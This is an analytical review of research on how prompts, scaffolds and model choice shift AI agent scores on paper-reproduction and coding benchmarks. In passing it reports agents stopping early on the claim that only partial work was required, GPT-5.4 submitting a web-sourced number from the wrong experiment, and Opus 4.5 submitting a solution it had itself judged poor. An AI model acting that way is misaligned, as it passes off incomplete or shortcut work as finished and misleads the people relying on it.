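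For each technique, a language model received the paper, at least one example input with its correct output, and the same instructions each time. It then wrote two prompts. The "black-box" prompt describes the task, the input and output formats, and the example, but not how the technique works. The "white-box" prompt adds a list of steps based on the paper's method. For a technique that fills in missing arguments in a line of code, these steps include finding the incomplete call, listing the available variables, and reasoning about each missing position.

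Salsabil and colleagues adjusted the fixed instructions on five papers, but only until the prompts had the right structure. They didn't use performance results to improve the prompts, so this baseline had much less tuning than most hand-written prompts.

They gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got one call per input, with no tools and no chance to revise its answer. They spent up to $15 per paper, which covered the full dataset for 15 papers and a random sample for the other 20. To score the answers, they rebuilt each paper's evaluation and compared the results with the published ones.

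The better of the two prompts beat 13 of the 35 techniques outright (37%) and had mixed results against another nine. The prompts lost to the remaining 13. Salsabil and colleagues report a range of 37% to 63% because the upper figure includes the nine mixed results, for a total of 22 out of 35.

The upper figure is generous, because a mixed result doesn't mean that the prompt could replace the technique. In one case, the task was to find 111 flaws in programs that run on a blockchain. The white-box prompt found them all but raised 186 false alarms. The original technique missed eight and raised no false alarms, so most users would probably prefer it.

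Two of the labels also don't match the study's definitions. The study labels a program repair technique as clearly beaten, although neither prompt matched it on Java, where the better prompt scored 66% and the technique scored 86%. It labels a technique for translating requirements into formal logic as mixed, although the better prompt tied with it on four datasets and lost on the other two. Correcting both labels changes the range to 34–60%. Two of the clear wins came only from the white-box prompt, so a researcher who had picked the black-box prompt beforehand would have missed them.

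Salsabil and colleagues tested the prompts together with a newer model, Sonnet 4.6. Many of the original techniques used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or other models from 2024, and some used much smaller ones. The study didn't run the techniques on Sonnet 4.6 or the prompts on the older models, so it can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. The result shows how quickly a published system can fall behind if nobody updates it, but the same system might still beat the single prompt if both used Sonnet 4.6. Some of the test questions are also old enough that the models may have seen the answers in training.

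Describing the technique in the prompt gave no consistent benefit. The white-box prompts, which included this description, were 80% longer on average than the black-box prompts. The black-box prompt did better on 14 papers and the white-box prompt on 12, with mixed results on nine. Some techniques depend on programs that analyze or run code, and a model without tools can't carry out those steps however well the prompt describes them.

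Single prompts did best at writing code, where they clearly beat six of nine techniques. In bug finding, they lost to seven techniques and had mixed results against three. Reproducing a paper is mostly writing code, so there is some reason to expect a simple prompt to do well there too. But Salsabil and colleagues excluded 19 papers because their inputs were too large, and reproducing a paper requires a whole working repository, which is much harder to produce in one call.

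The pattern is similar on PaperBench Code-Dev, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% with the simple BasicAgent scaffold. Lin and colleagues' improved version of PaperCoder scored 78.6% with GPT-4.1, and ReproAgent scored 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores don't show that the specialized systems are useless, because the simple baseline used a much newer model, as in the ICSE study, and the judges may also differ.

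### Starting from one line or from a year of work

A static prompt can be anything from a single line to a prompt refined over a long time, and the choice affects how good a new method looks in comparison. Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, tested both extremes on a system that searches the web and writes long, referenced answers. Four kinds of agents plan the search, read documents, combine the findings and write the report. In one version, each agent had a one-line prompt. In the other, the agents had prompts from a product of Zeta Alpha, the company where the three work. Experts had refined these prompts for more than a year.

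Several programs then revised the prompts automatically. The most successful was based on a method called GEPA, which runs the system on a few training questions and has a model read the grades and the record of what the agents did. The model writes a new prompt for one of the four agents, and GEPA keeps it only if the grades on those questions improve. The scores below are averages over 50 other questions about computer science, on a scale from 0 to 1.

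| Revision method | Starting from one-line prompts | Starting from expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.667 |
| OpenAI's prompt optimizer | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| TextGrad | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| GEPA | 0.685 | 0.670 |
| GEPA with instructions written for this task | 0.705 | 0.701 |

The best revised prompts scored 0.192 higher than the one-line prompts but only 0.038 higher than the expert ones. If Câmara and colleagues had used only the one-line prompts as their baseline, automatic revision would have looked about five times as effective. With 50 questions and no significance tests, the advantage over the expert prompts could be due to chance. All the agents and the judge also used the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

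The grading may also have favored the revised prompts. Citations, verbatim excerpts and a suitable level of difficulty account for 40% of the score on every question, and a program that receives the grades can revise a prompt to require them. The experts had written their prompts for a commercial product, whose users may want something else. OpenAI's optimizer, which rewrites a prompt without using any grades, improved the one-line prompts much less and did not improve the expert prompts.

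### Revising the prompt during a run

GEPA finishes revising the prompt before the test, so the prompt is still static during the test. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt while the agent is working. When the agent makes an error or completes part of a task, another model reads the record and writes a short guideline, which the system adds to the agent's prompt. After an error caused by an undefined variable, for example, the guideline could be to define all variables in all code. The system discards task-specific guidelines when the task ends and keeps more general ones for later tasks.

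On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools, the success rate rose from 32.7% with static prompts to 57.0% with SCOPE. But 10.9 points of this gain came from running two versions of the agent, one that favors speed and one that favors thoroughness, and counting a question as solved if either got it right. A user without the answers would have to guess which version to trust. With only one version, SCOPE scored 46.1%, so 13.3 points is a better estimate of what changing the prompt adds.

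The static baseline was also weak. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, the baseline agent scored 14.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its underlying models, scored 18.8% on its own. In 70 recorded cases, the agent tried to call "final_answer", although the tool's name was "final_answer_tool" and the error message listed the valid names. Someone who had read these logs could probably have fixed the problem by adding one sentence to the static prompt. Starace and colleagues made this kind of repair to BasicAgent's prompt before they settled on its final wording. Pei and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a static prompt with such repairs, so some of SCOPE's gain may come from correcting mistakes that a person could have corrected beforehand.

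SCOPE did help in other settings. It raised scores by 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software. Repairing software is closer to reproducing a paper than answering questions is, but the agent starts with a working repository instead of a paper.

### Revising the prompt or just trying again

Automatic revision uses many extra runs, and an agent with a fixed prompt could use those runs for more attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their revision method, AHE, can change the tools and other parts of the scaffold as well as the prompts. Each method had a budget of five rounds, and the scores are averages over three models.

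When the agents had no tests to check their work, a single attempt with the original scaffold succeeded 68.2% of the time. After AHE revised the scaffold, the rate was 67.4%. When the model made five attempts with the original scaffold and submitted the one it rated best, the rate was 72.3%. When tests were available to select a correct attempt, repeated attempts reached 82.0%, while the best revised scaffold scored 69.7% with one attempt per task. The results without tests are more relevant to PaperBench, because its agents don't have access to the rubric.

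Revision worked better in long computer games, where it beat repeated attempts at improvement with a fixed scaffold by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. Wang and colleagues point out that these games are unfamiliar to the models and give detailed feedback. Reproducing a paper can also take a long time, but apart from error messages and the numbers in the paper, the agent gets much less feedback on whether its work is right.

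The poor results on Terminal-Bench may partly be due to the revision method. *HarnessCompass* (2026) introduces a method that accepts only general changes to a scaffold, not ones that fit a particular task. After revision on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold solved 60.4% of the other 450 with one attempt each, compared with 54.7% for AHE. The original scaffold's overall score implies a rate of about 51.6% on the same 450 tasks, so the new method gained almost nine points on tasks it hadn't used.

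Lessons from earlier work can also help one model and hurt another. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI research and development tasks, in which agents improve models and software. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

### The missing test on paper reproduction

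Nobody seems to have published a test of automatic prompt revision on a paper reproduction benchmark. Lin and colleagues come close, but their agents revise the plan and the code while the prompts stay fixed. *EvoMaster* (2026) presents an "evolving" agent framework that scored 74.4% on PaperBench Code-Dev, compared with 49.1% for Codex and 39.7% for OpenHands. Because these are different agents, the comparison can't isolate the effect of revising prompts. EvoMaster also uses a judge's feedback to repair its code, which could explain much of its lead.

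A useful test would compare the revised prompt with a static prompt that someone had improved by reading the logs, and with repeated attempts at the same cost. It would also need separate papers for revising the prompt and measuring the result. This is hard with PaperBench because using half of its 20 papers for revision would leave only ten for the test.

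## How far can a change of instructions move the score?

In the first PaperBench experiments, changing the prompts and removing the option to stop early nearly doubled one model's score and cut another's by almost a quarter, which reversed their ranking. The same change barely affected the average scores of two newer models in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how a small rewording affects scores on a paper reproduction benchmark, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed.

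### From BasicAgent to IterativeAgent

Starace and colleagues revised BasicAgent's system prompt to counter the failures they had seen in trial runs. For example, they told the model to work bit by bit and warned it that the file reader shows only part of a file at a time. To discourage early stopping, they also renamed the "submit" tool, which ends the run, as an "end task" tool. They told the model not to use it until the code could reproduce every result.

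Most models still stopped early, usually on the grounds that their instructions required only a partial reproduction. The benchmark's task instructions may have encouraged this reading. The task is to reproduce as many of the core contributions as possible in the time available, and the instructions include an explanation of partial credit.

Starace and colleagues then built IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the run, so the model has to work until its time is up. They also changed the system prompt and added a message telling the model to take only the next step. They describe this message in one place as part of every query, and in another as something the scaffold adds after a reply without a tool call, so it isn't clear how often the models received it.

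| | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Working in small steps | In the system prompt | In the system prompt and the new message |
| Replicating the whole paper | The system prompt insists on it | Not in the system prompt |
| Testing reproduce.sh | The system prompt insists on it | Not in the system prompt |
| Keeping the code tidy | Not in the system prompt | In the system prompt |
| Ending the run early | Possible | Impossible |

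Both system prompts include the same line about working bit by bit. The new prompt mainly removes text from the old one, although the task instructions still ask for the script.

### Scores from 2025

Starace and colleagues ran three models with both agents, for up to 12 hours per paper. The table shows the full score and the share of credit for each of the three types of requirement, all in percent.

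| Model | Agent | Full score | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1 | IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini | IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

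Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent and trailed it by 8.3 points with IterativeAgent. This 16-point swing is larger than o1's entire score with BasicAgent. Anyone who had seen only one of the two experiments would have concluded that one model was better at rebuilding papers, when that was true with only one of the agents.

The gain for o1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, because its average rose on all 20 papers. Claude's result is less consistent, as its average fell on 14 papers and rose on six. The drop may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because Claude's scores on the individual papers average 19.8% with BasicAgent, not the 21.0% that Starace and colleagues report. A score of 19.8% would still put Claude well ahead of o1. More than a third of o3-mini's gain came from one paper, on which its average rose from 2.0% to 45.5%.

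The scores are now out of date, but the experiment is still the clearest example on a reproduction benchmark of the same models ranking differently when researchers changed the agent around them.

### More code, but not more working code

Almost all of o1's gain came from code. Its credit for code more than doubled, while its credit for execution fell slightly, within the margin of error. It matched none of the papers' results with either agent. Almost all of o3-mini's gain also came from code, where its credit tripled, while its credit for execution and for matching results hardly changed.

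IterativeAgent therefore got o1 to write much more of what the papers describe, but didn't make it any better at getting experiments to run or producing the right numbers. In the film review example, an agent that had written only the loading code would now also write the filter and the training script, but would still submit a reproduce.sh that crashes. The gain reflects persistence and coverage, and o1 must already have been able to write the extra code, since the model hadn't changed.

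Dropping the reminder to test reproduce.sh may have lowered the execution score, but no experiment tested this. A longer run helped a little. When Starace and colleagues gave o1 36 hours with IterativeAgent, its code score stayed about the same, at 42.4%, while its execution score rose to 7.4% and its results score to 1.4%. Its overall score rose only to 26.0%.

Judging by the code column, the change of agent would have shifted the gap between Claude and o1 twice as much on Code-Dev as on the full benchmark, from a 16-point lead for Claude to a 16-point deficit.

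Persistence also seems to matter on *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests agents on astrophysics papers. The best agent's median run lasted more than 12 times as long as the worst agent's, and *ReplicationBench* attributes part of the difference between models to persistence. But long runs could also result from ability, because an agent that keeps making progress has more reason to continue.

### The wording or the missing stop tool?

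Starace and colleagues changed the system prompt, added a message and removed the stop tool all at once. They take the results as a sign of how sensitive models are to prompting, but their experiment can't show how much the wording contributed. Separating the effect of the wording from that of removing the tool would take at least two more agents, one with BasicAgent's prompts and no stop tool, and one with IterativeAgent's prompts and the tool still available.

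The team suspected that the first of these might have put Claude ahead of o1's 24.4%, but didn't run it. The logs give some reason to doubt this. Claude was the only model that did not frequently finish early with BasicAgent, so removing the stop tool should have changed little for it, and the extra time would have had to add at least 3.4 points.

The prompts are the more likely cause of Claude's drop. If Claude was already using most of its time, the main change was the text. It lost the instructions stressing a complete replication, and it may have received repeated messages to take one step at a time. The two explanations are harder to tell apart for o1, which often stopped early and also tended to try to do everything at once.

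Starace and colleagues conclude that their tuning suited OpenAI's o-series better than Claude. Salunkhe and colleagues gave their RECLAIM agents no model-specific guidance, arguing that a heavily engineered scaffold favors the models it was tuned on. This avoids that bias, but a bare prompt can still disadvantage a model that tends to stop early unless told not to.

### Later comparisons of the two agents

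*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tested both agents with o3-mini on five papers from PaperBench Code-Dev, as baselines for a method that gives agents code from related papers. IterativeAgent scored 24.6% and BasicAgent 17.9%, each the best of three attempts. IterativeAgent did better on four of the five papers. Both agents had only one hour, so IterativeAgent's advantage doesn't depend on forcing the model to work for 12 hours.

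The advantage had almost disappeared by April 2026, when *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested both agents on the full benchmark with two newer models. Each agent had 24 hours per paper, and GPT-5.4 was the judge.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | BasicAgent, cost per paper | IterativeAgent, cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 19.3% | 20.6% | $6.25 | $27.44 |
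| GLM-5 | 22.6% | 22.4% | $4.90 | $54.90 |

Newer models still seem to stop early with BasicAgent, which is the problem IterativeAgent was meant to fix. IterativeAgent cost four times as much as BasicAgent with Gemini-3-Flash and 11 times as much with GLM-5, so the models must have done far less work with BasicAgent. The extra work didn't raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found that relatively little of it went into building the code, and argue that more rounds help only when the agent can preserve and reuse what it learned in earlier ones.

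The two agents' scores on individual papers sometimes differed widely, which the averages don't show. With either model, the difference averaged 5.6 points per paper, and IterativeAgent did better on 12 of the 20 papers. On a paper about adaptive pruning, Gemini-3-Flash scored 24.5% with BasicAgent and 3.1% with IterativeAgent. On one about simulation-based inference, it scored 20.9% with BasicAgent and 45.1% with IterativeAgent.

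Some of this is probably chance, because Chen and colleagues report only one score per paper for each agent, and repeated runs can differ a lot. In the 2025 experiments, o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8% on one paper in three runs with the same agent. But GLM-5's scores on the two papers above moved by 19 and 11 points, in the same direction as Gemini's each time, so which agent does better may depend on the paper as well as on chance. If so, a researcher who tests two prompts on only a few papers could get very different results depending on which papers they choose.

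### Changing the wording and nothing else

No published test seems to isolate the effect of a minor rewording on a paper reproduction benchmark. In the closest test, on social science code, Alizadeh and colleagues added a prompt that helped Codex but not Claude Code. The prompt also changed what the agents were supposed to do, so evidence on rewording has to come from other tasks.

*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) altered descriptions of programming tasks by adding typing errors, swapping words for synonyms, or having a language model paraphrase the text. It then compared the programs that four older models wrote from the original and altered descriptions, scoring the similarity of their code structure from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

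Typing errors reduced similarity the most, to about 0.3 once they affected 60% of the characters. Synonyms and paraphrases caused an initial drop and then a slow decline. The code was most stable on old, widely published exercises, which the models had probably seen in training, and least stable on 22 open-ended tasks that the team wrote. On those tasks, similarity fell below 0.5 after changes to only 10% of the text.

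Reproducing a paper is more like the open-ended tasks. But even when a model received the same open-ended description again, the similarity was only about 0.7, so the rewording explains only part of the difference. The study also didn't check whether the programs worked. Two correct programs can have quite different structures, and both would earn credit on PaperBench.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did measure success, and with much newer models. They tested 15, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA's general questions and on simulated customer service. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of every task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, small typing errors and sentence fragments. The team then calculated:

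prompt robustness = success rate on reworded tasks ÷ success rate on original tasks, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that solves 60% of the original tasks and 54% of the reworded ones has a robustness of 0.9. Robustness varied substantially between models, and the newest models were generally a little more robust than older ones. Many models handled broken tools better than reworded requests.

This measure can miss some effects of wording. Its maximum is 1, so it can't show an increase in the success rate. The ratio also stays the same if a rewording helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others. The team reworded the tasks, whereas researchers who adapt a baseline more often edit the system prompt, which applies to every task.

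The best evidence on coding agents comes from *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026). Weinberger and Hozez, who work at the company PointFive, tested seven models on 24 coding tasks with 18 versions of the user's instructions. They fixed their hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The nine main versions differed only in their advice on how to work, with the goal, the conditions for success and the test command kept word for word the same.

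The six open-weight models produced 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning text when advised to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. The advice didn't raise their success rate, which was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% with the ordinary instructions. The agents typically worked out about three extra solutions and then discarded them. Repeating the task description, which made the prompt longer without adding new instructions, had almost no effect on cost.

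Weinberger and Hozez conclude that a prompt's effect depends on the work it asks for, not on its length. For PaperBench, this would mean that the continue message and the demand for a complete replication matter more than the capital letters. But the success rate in their study started at 96.5%, so no prompt could have raised it by more than 3.5 percentage points. PaperBench leaves much more room for a prompt to help, and its agents have to decide when they have done enough.

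In one of their follow-up experiments, agents received an unclear specification and advice to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. Three of five attempts failed the hidden tests because the agents hadn't opened a file in the repository that contained the requirements. Under the ordinary instructions, none of five failed. Five attempts are very few, but papers are often unclear too, and an agent that stops reading early could easily miss a setting in an appendix.

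Wording can have a much larger effect when the agent has no fixed task. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents in simulated public service settings mostly decided for themselves what to do. Llama produced some work in 53% of its runs with the original prompt, and in 80% to 100% with two rewordings. In 60% of its runs with the original prompt in an education setting, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction. The share was 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Each rewording had only ten runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%. Paper reproduction falls between these settings and the coding tasks, because the goal is fixed but the agent chooses what to work on and for how long.

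Adding information to a prompt can change the score far more than adding advice or rewording it. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tests whether agents can find and fix many bugs in one run without bug reports. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of the bugs with a simple scaffold. It fixed 19.2% when the prompt also listed the affected files and the lines to edit, and 75.3% when the prompt included the original bug reports. In the film review task, the equivalent would be a sentence telling the agent that length is measured in words. That sentence would take up less space than most of the advice in BasicAgent's prompt, and it would remove one of the choices the agent is supposed to make itself.

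## Does a difference in scores come from the prompt, the scaffold or the model?

Most published comparisons can't separate the effects of the prompt, the scaffold and the model, because researchers who swap agents usually change the prompts and scaffold together, and sometimes the model too. Very few experiments change only the prompt. On CORE-Bench, a new scaffold nearly doubled one model's score and seemed to lower another's. In larger tests on software repair, switching between well-made scaffolds usually changes scores little, and switching models changes them more.

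### One scaffold for every model

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University and elsewhere built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare models on equal terms. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), they looked for earlier tests of nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the models with the same scaffold. They therefore chose standard scaffolds for each benchmark and made 21,730 attempts with them, at a cost of about $40,000. For CORE-Bench, they used a general-purpose scaffold and CORE-Agent, which has custom prompts and tools for that benchmark.

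A weak shared scaffold can still rank models fairly if it raises or lowers all their scores by about the same amount. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives some of HAL's scores on software repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for such tasks, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower with the general-purpose scaffold, so Sonnet led by 22 points with either one.

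The ranking becomes unreliable when the scaffold's effect depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. HAL's designers had assumed any interactions would be small.

### Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent and Claude Code

That assumption failed in December 2025, when Nicholas Carlini ran four Claude models in Claude Code on the hard level of CORE-Bench. The table compares his results with HAL's scores for CORE-Agent, before anyone corrected the grading by hand.

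| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 appeared to be worse than the older Opus 4.1. With Claude Code, it was far better.

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks. The 16-task gain for Opus 4.5 is much too large to be chance, but the four-task loss for Opus 4.1 could be. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard has four scores for Opus 4.1 with HAL's own scaffolds and different reasoning settings, ranging from 33% to 51%, and the comparison uses the highest of these. So there is good evidence that Claude Code helped Opus 4.5, but only weak evidence that it hurt Opus 4.1.

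In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Sayash Kapoor, one of HAL's creators, conjectured that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. He also conjectured that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

If tuning is the cause, independent researchers will struggle to build a scaffold that is fair to every company's models, and the companies will have an advantage over outside developers. If the instructions are the cause, researchers can fix the problem by deleting some text.

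The two explanations also predict different results. If tuning is the cause, each model should score best in its own maker's scaffold. If the cause is instructions that hinder strong models, any strong model should score lower in CORE-Agent, whoever made it, and Opus 4.6 should lose at least as much as Opus 4.5.

### The results from June 2026

Nadgir and colleagues ran three models, each in three scaffolds, on the corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1. The model maker's own scaffold is Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Opus models.

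| Model | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were about equal in OpenCode and in their makers' scaffolds, but Opus 4.6 led by 49 points in CORE-Agent. Moving from CORE-Agent to the maker's scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score by 44 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by eight, so no single number describes how much the scaffold contributes.

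The tuning conjecture fits these results fairly well. All three models did better in their maker's scaffold than in OpenCode under the same limits on time and retries. But Codex and Claude Code might be better scaffolds for any model. Running GPT-5.4 in Claude Code and Opus in Codex would help settle this, but the study includes neither combination.

Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent is only weak evidence against the tuning conjecture. The model solved just three more tasks there than in Claude Code. If the two scaffolds were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that the same scaffold won all three tasks on which they differed. CORE-Agent also had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. In one of its three failures in Claude Code, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer when time ran out.

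The same perfect score is a bigger problem for the conjecture about instructions, because the instructions should have hurt Opus 4.6 too. GPT-5.4 did very badly in CORE-Agent, as that conjecture predicts, but the instructions may not be the reason. In at least two of the tasks it failed, links in the CORE-Agent workspace were broken. In one, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 had a similar fault on the same task, but it repaired the links and passed. Some of the 49-point gap between the models therefore comes from how well each handled a faulty set-up.

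### Had CORE-Agent changed?

Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent rose from 42% in 2025 to 82% in June 2026, although the model and the scaffold's name were the same. Better grading can explain only part of the rise. Correcting the eight grading errors in December could have raised the number of solved tasks from 19 to at most 27 out of 44, or 61%. Later repairs and new tasks may account for the rest, but they didn't make the benchmark easier for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, whose score fell from 95% after the December corrections to 90% on v1.1.

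CORE-Agent may also have changed. There seems to be no published record of whether anyone edited its prompts between the two experiments, and the conjecture about instructions depends on whether they did. If the prompts stayed the same, they can't be the main reason that Opus 4.5 did so badly in 2025. If someone removed the detailed instructions, the jump to 82% would be evidence that those instructions had been harmful.

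Even a routine update can change scores this much. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex than in version 0.130. In the newer version, the agent ran about two thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much output. They don't identify the cause. A paper that names the model but not the Codex version may therefore omit something that affects scores more than the method being tested.

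### How a scaffold changes the agent's strategy

Targeted fixes to the authors' code succeeded more often than rewrites (95.2% compared with 67.8%). Agents made targeted fixes in 82% of cases with the Codex scaffold, but in only 49% with the CORE-Agent scaffold.

If every case without a targeted fix was a rewrite, moving 33% of cases from targeted fixes to rewrites would lower the success rate by roughly nine points (0.33 × 27.4). Across the runs in the comparison, Codex agents averaged 96% and CORE-Agent agents 78%, so the choice of strategy could explain about half of the gap. The true share may be smaller, because agents may have rewritten the code more often on hard tasks.

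Scaffolds also affected how agents found their answers. In the film review example from earlier in this report, an agent could read the accuracy from the measuring script's printed output or estimate it from a bar chart. GPT-5.4 read answers from images in 1% of its runs in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. For Opus 4.5, the share was 3% in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent.

Reading a chart can be reliable. After a clean run of the paper's code, it led to the right answer 93% of the time. But when agents had abandoned the code and fallen back on an image, they were right only about half the time. Opus 4.6 also read many more images in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, yet it passed every task. In one task, the vision tool gave it the wrong group from a plot, and Opus caught the mistake by recalculating the result. A strong model can make up for a poor strategy, which may be why the same scaffold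 lowered GPT-5.4's score so much more.

### Equal scores, different tasks

Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in OpenCode and 32 in CORE-Agent, but each scaffold succeeded on six tasks where the other failed. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solvable in at least one scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the scaffold changes which tasks a model can solve.

That may be true, but two runs in the same scaffold would also differ. If every task had an 82.1% chance of success in each run, two runs would disagree on average on 29% of the tasks (2 × 0.821 × 0.179), which is between 11 and 12 of the 39. The actual number was 12. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so reruns should disagree less often than this, but only reruns could show how much less.

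Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, found the same pattern on a much larger set of software repair tasks. Out of 411 issues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder solved 100 in DeepSeek's scaffold and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 in both. The comparison used one result per issue from each scaffold, so it too doesn't measure how much a rerun would change the results.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard software repair tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed the outcome of 13%, and switching the model changed the outcome of 26%.

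They then checked whether the same scaffold solved the same tasks again. In a comparison of two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one scaffold of a pair solved a task in each round. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce. So a list of tasks that only one scaffold solved is weak evidence that it is especially good at them, unless it solves them again.

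Their results also show the limits of a 45-task benchmark, which would detect a true difference of 13 points between scaffolds only about half the time, and CORE-Bench v1.1 has even fewer tasks. The gaps of 36 and 44 points on the two versions of CORE-Bench are large enough to be convincing, but most of the other differences in the two tables above are not.

### Do the companies' own scaffolds have an advantage?

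METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared scaffolds on its own tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The prompts in Claude Code and Codex are much more elaborate than those in METR's general scaffolds and include advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over the scaffolds it compared them with. It resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, METR compared Codex with a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate actions, and Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

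These results make it less likely that Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench because Anthropic had tuned it for Claude Code. A model tuned so closely to Claude Code that it did poorly in other scaffolds should also have done poorly in METR's simple loop. It is more likely that something about CORE-Agent or its set-up lowered the model's score.

METR's test isn't conclusive, however. Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR thinks an extra prompt telling agents not to give up early might have improved their results. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI had adapted for Codex.

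In one run, the to-do list itself may have done harm. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. This is only an anecdote, but it fits Kapoor's conjecture about detailed instructions.

Liu and Han also found little or no advantage for the model maker's own scaffold when they tested newer models. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

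Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent, but their success rates differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over four models and about 445 tasks. The two scaffolds also have different tools, so this doesn't show that prompts never matter. But it is evidence that a long prompt doesn't generally help an agent or hold a strong model back.

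### When the combination matters

Specific combinations of model and scaffold can still do much better or worse. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. This is probably because OpenCode stops when a response reaches the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompts the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

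In a more extreme case from Zarzycki's experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 66 of 413 issues in Codex and only two in mini-SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has to put its command in the visible part of its reply, but gpt-oss sometimes produced reasoning and no visible reply. Someone who saw only the mini-SWE-agent score would badly underestimate the model.

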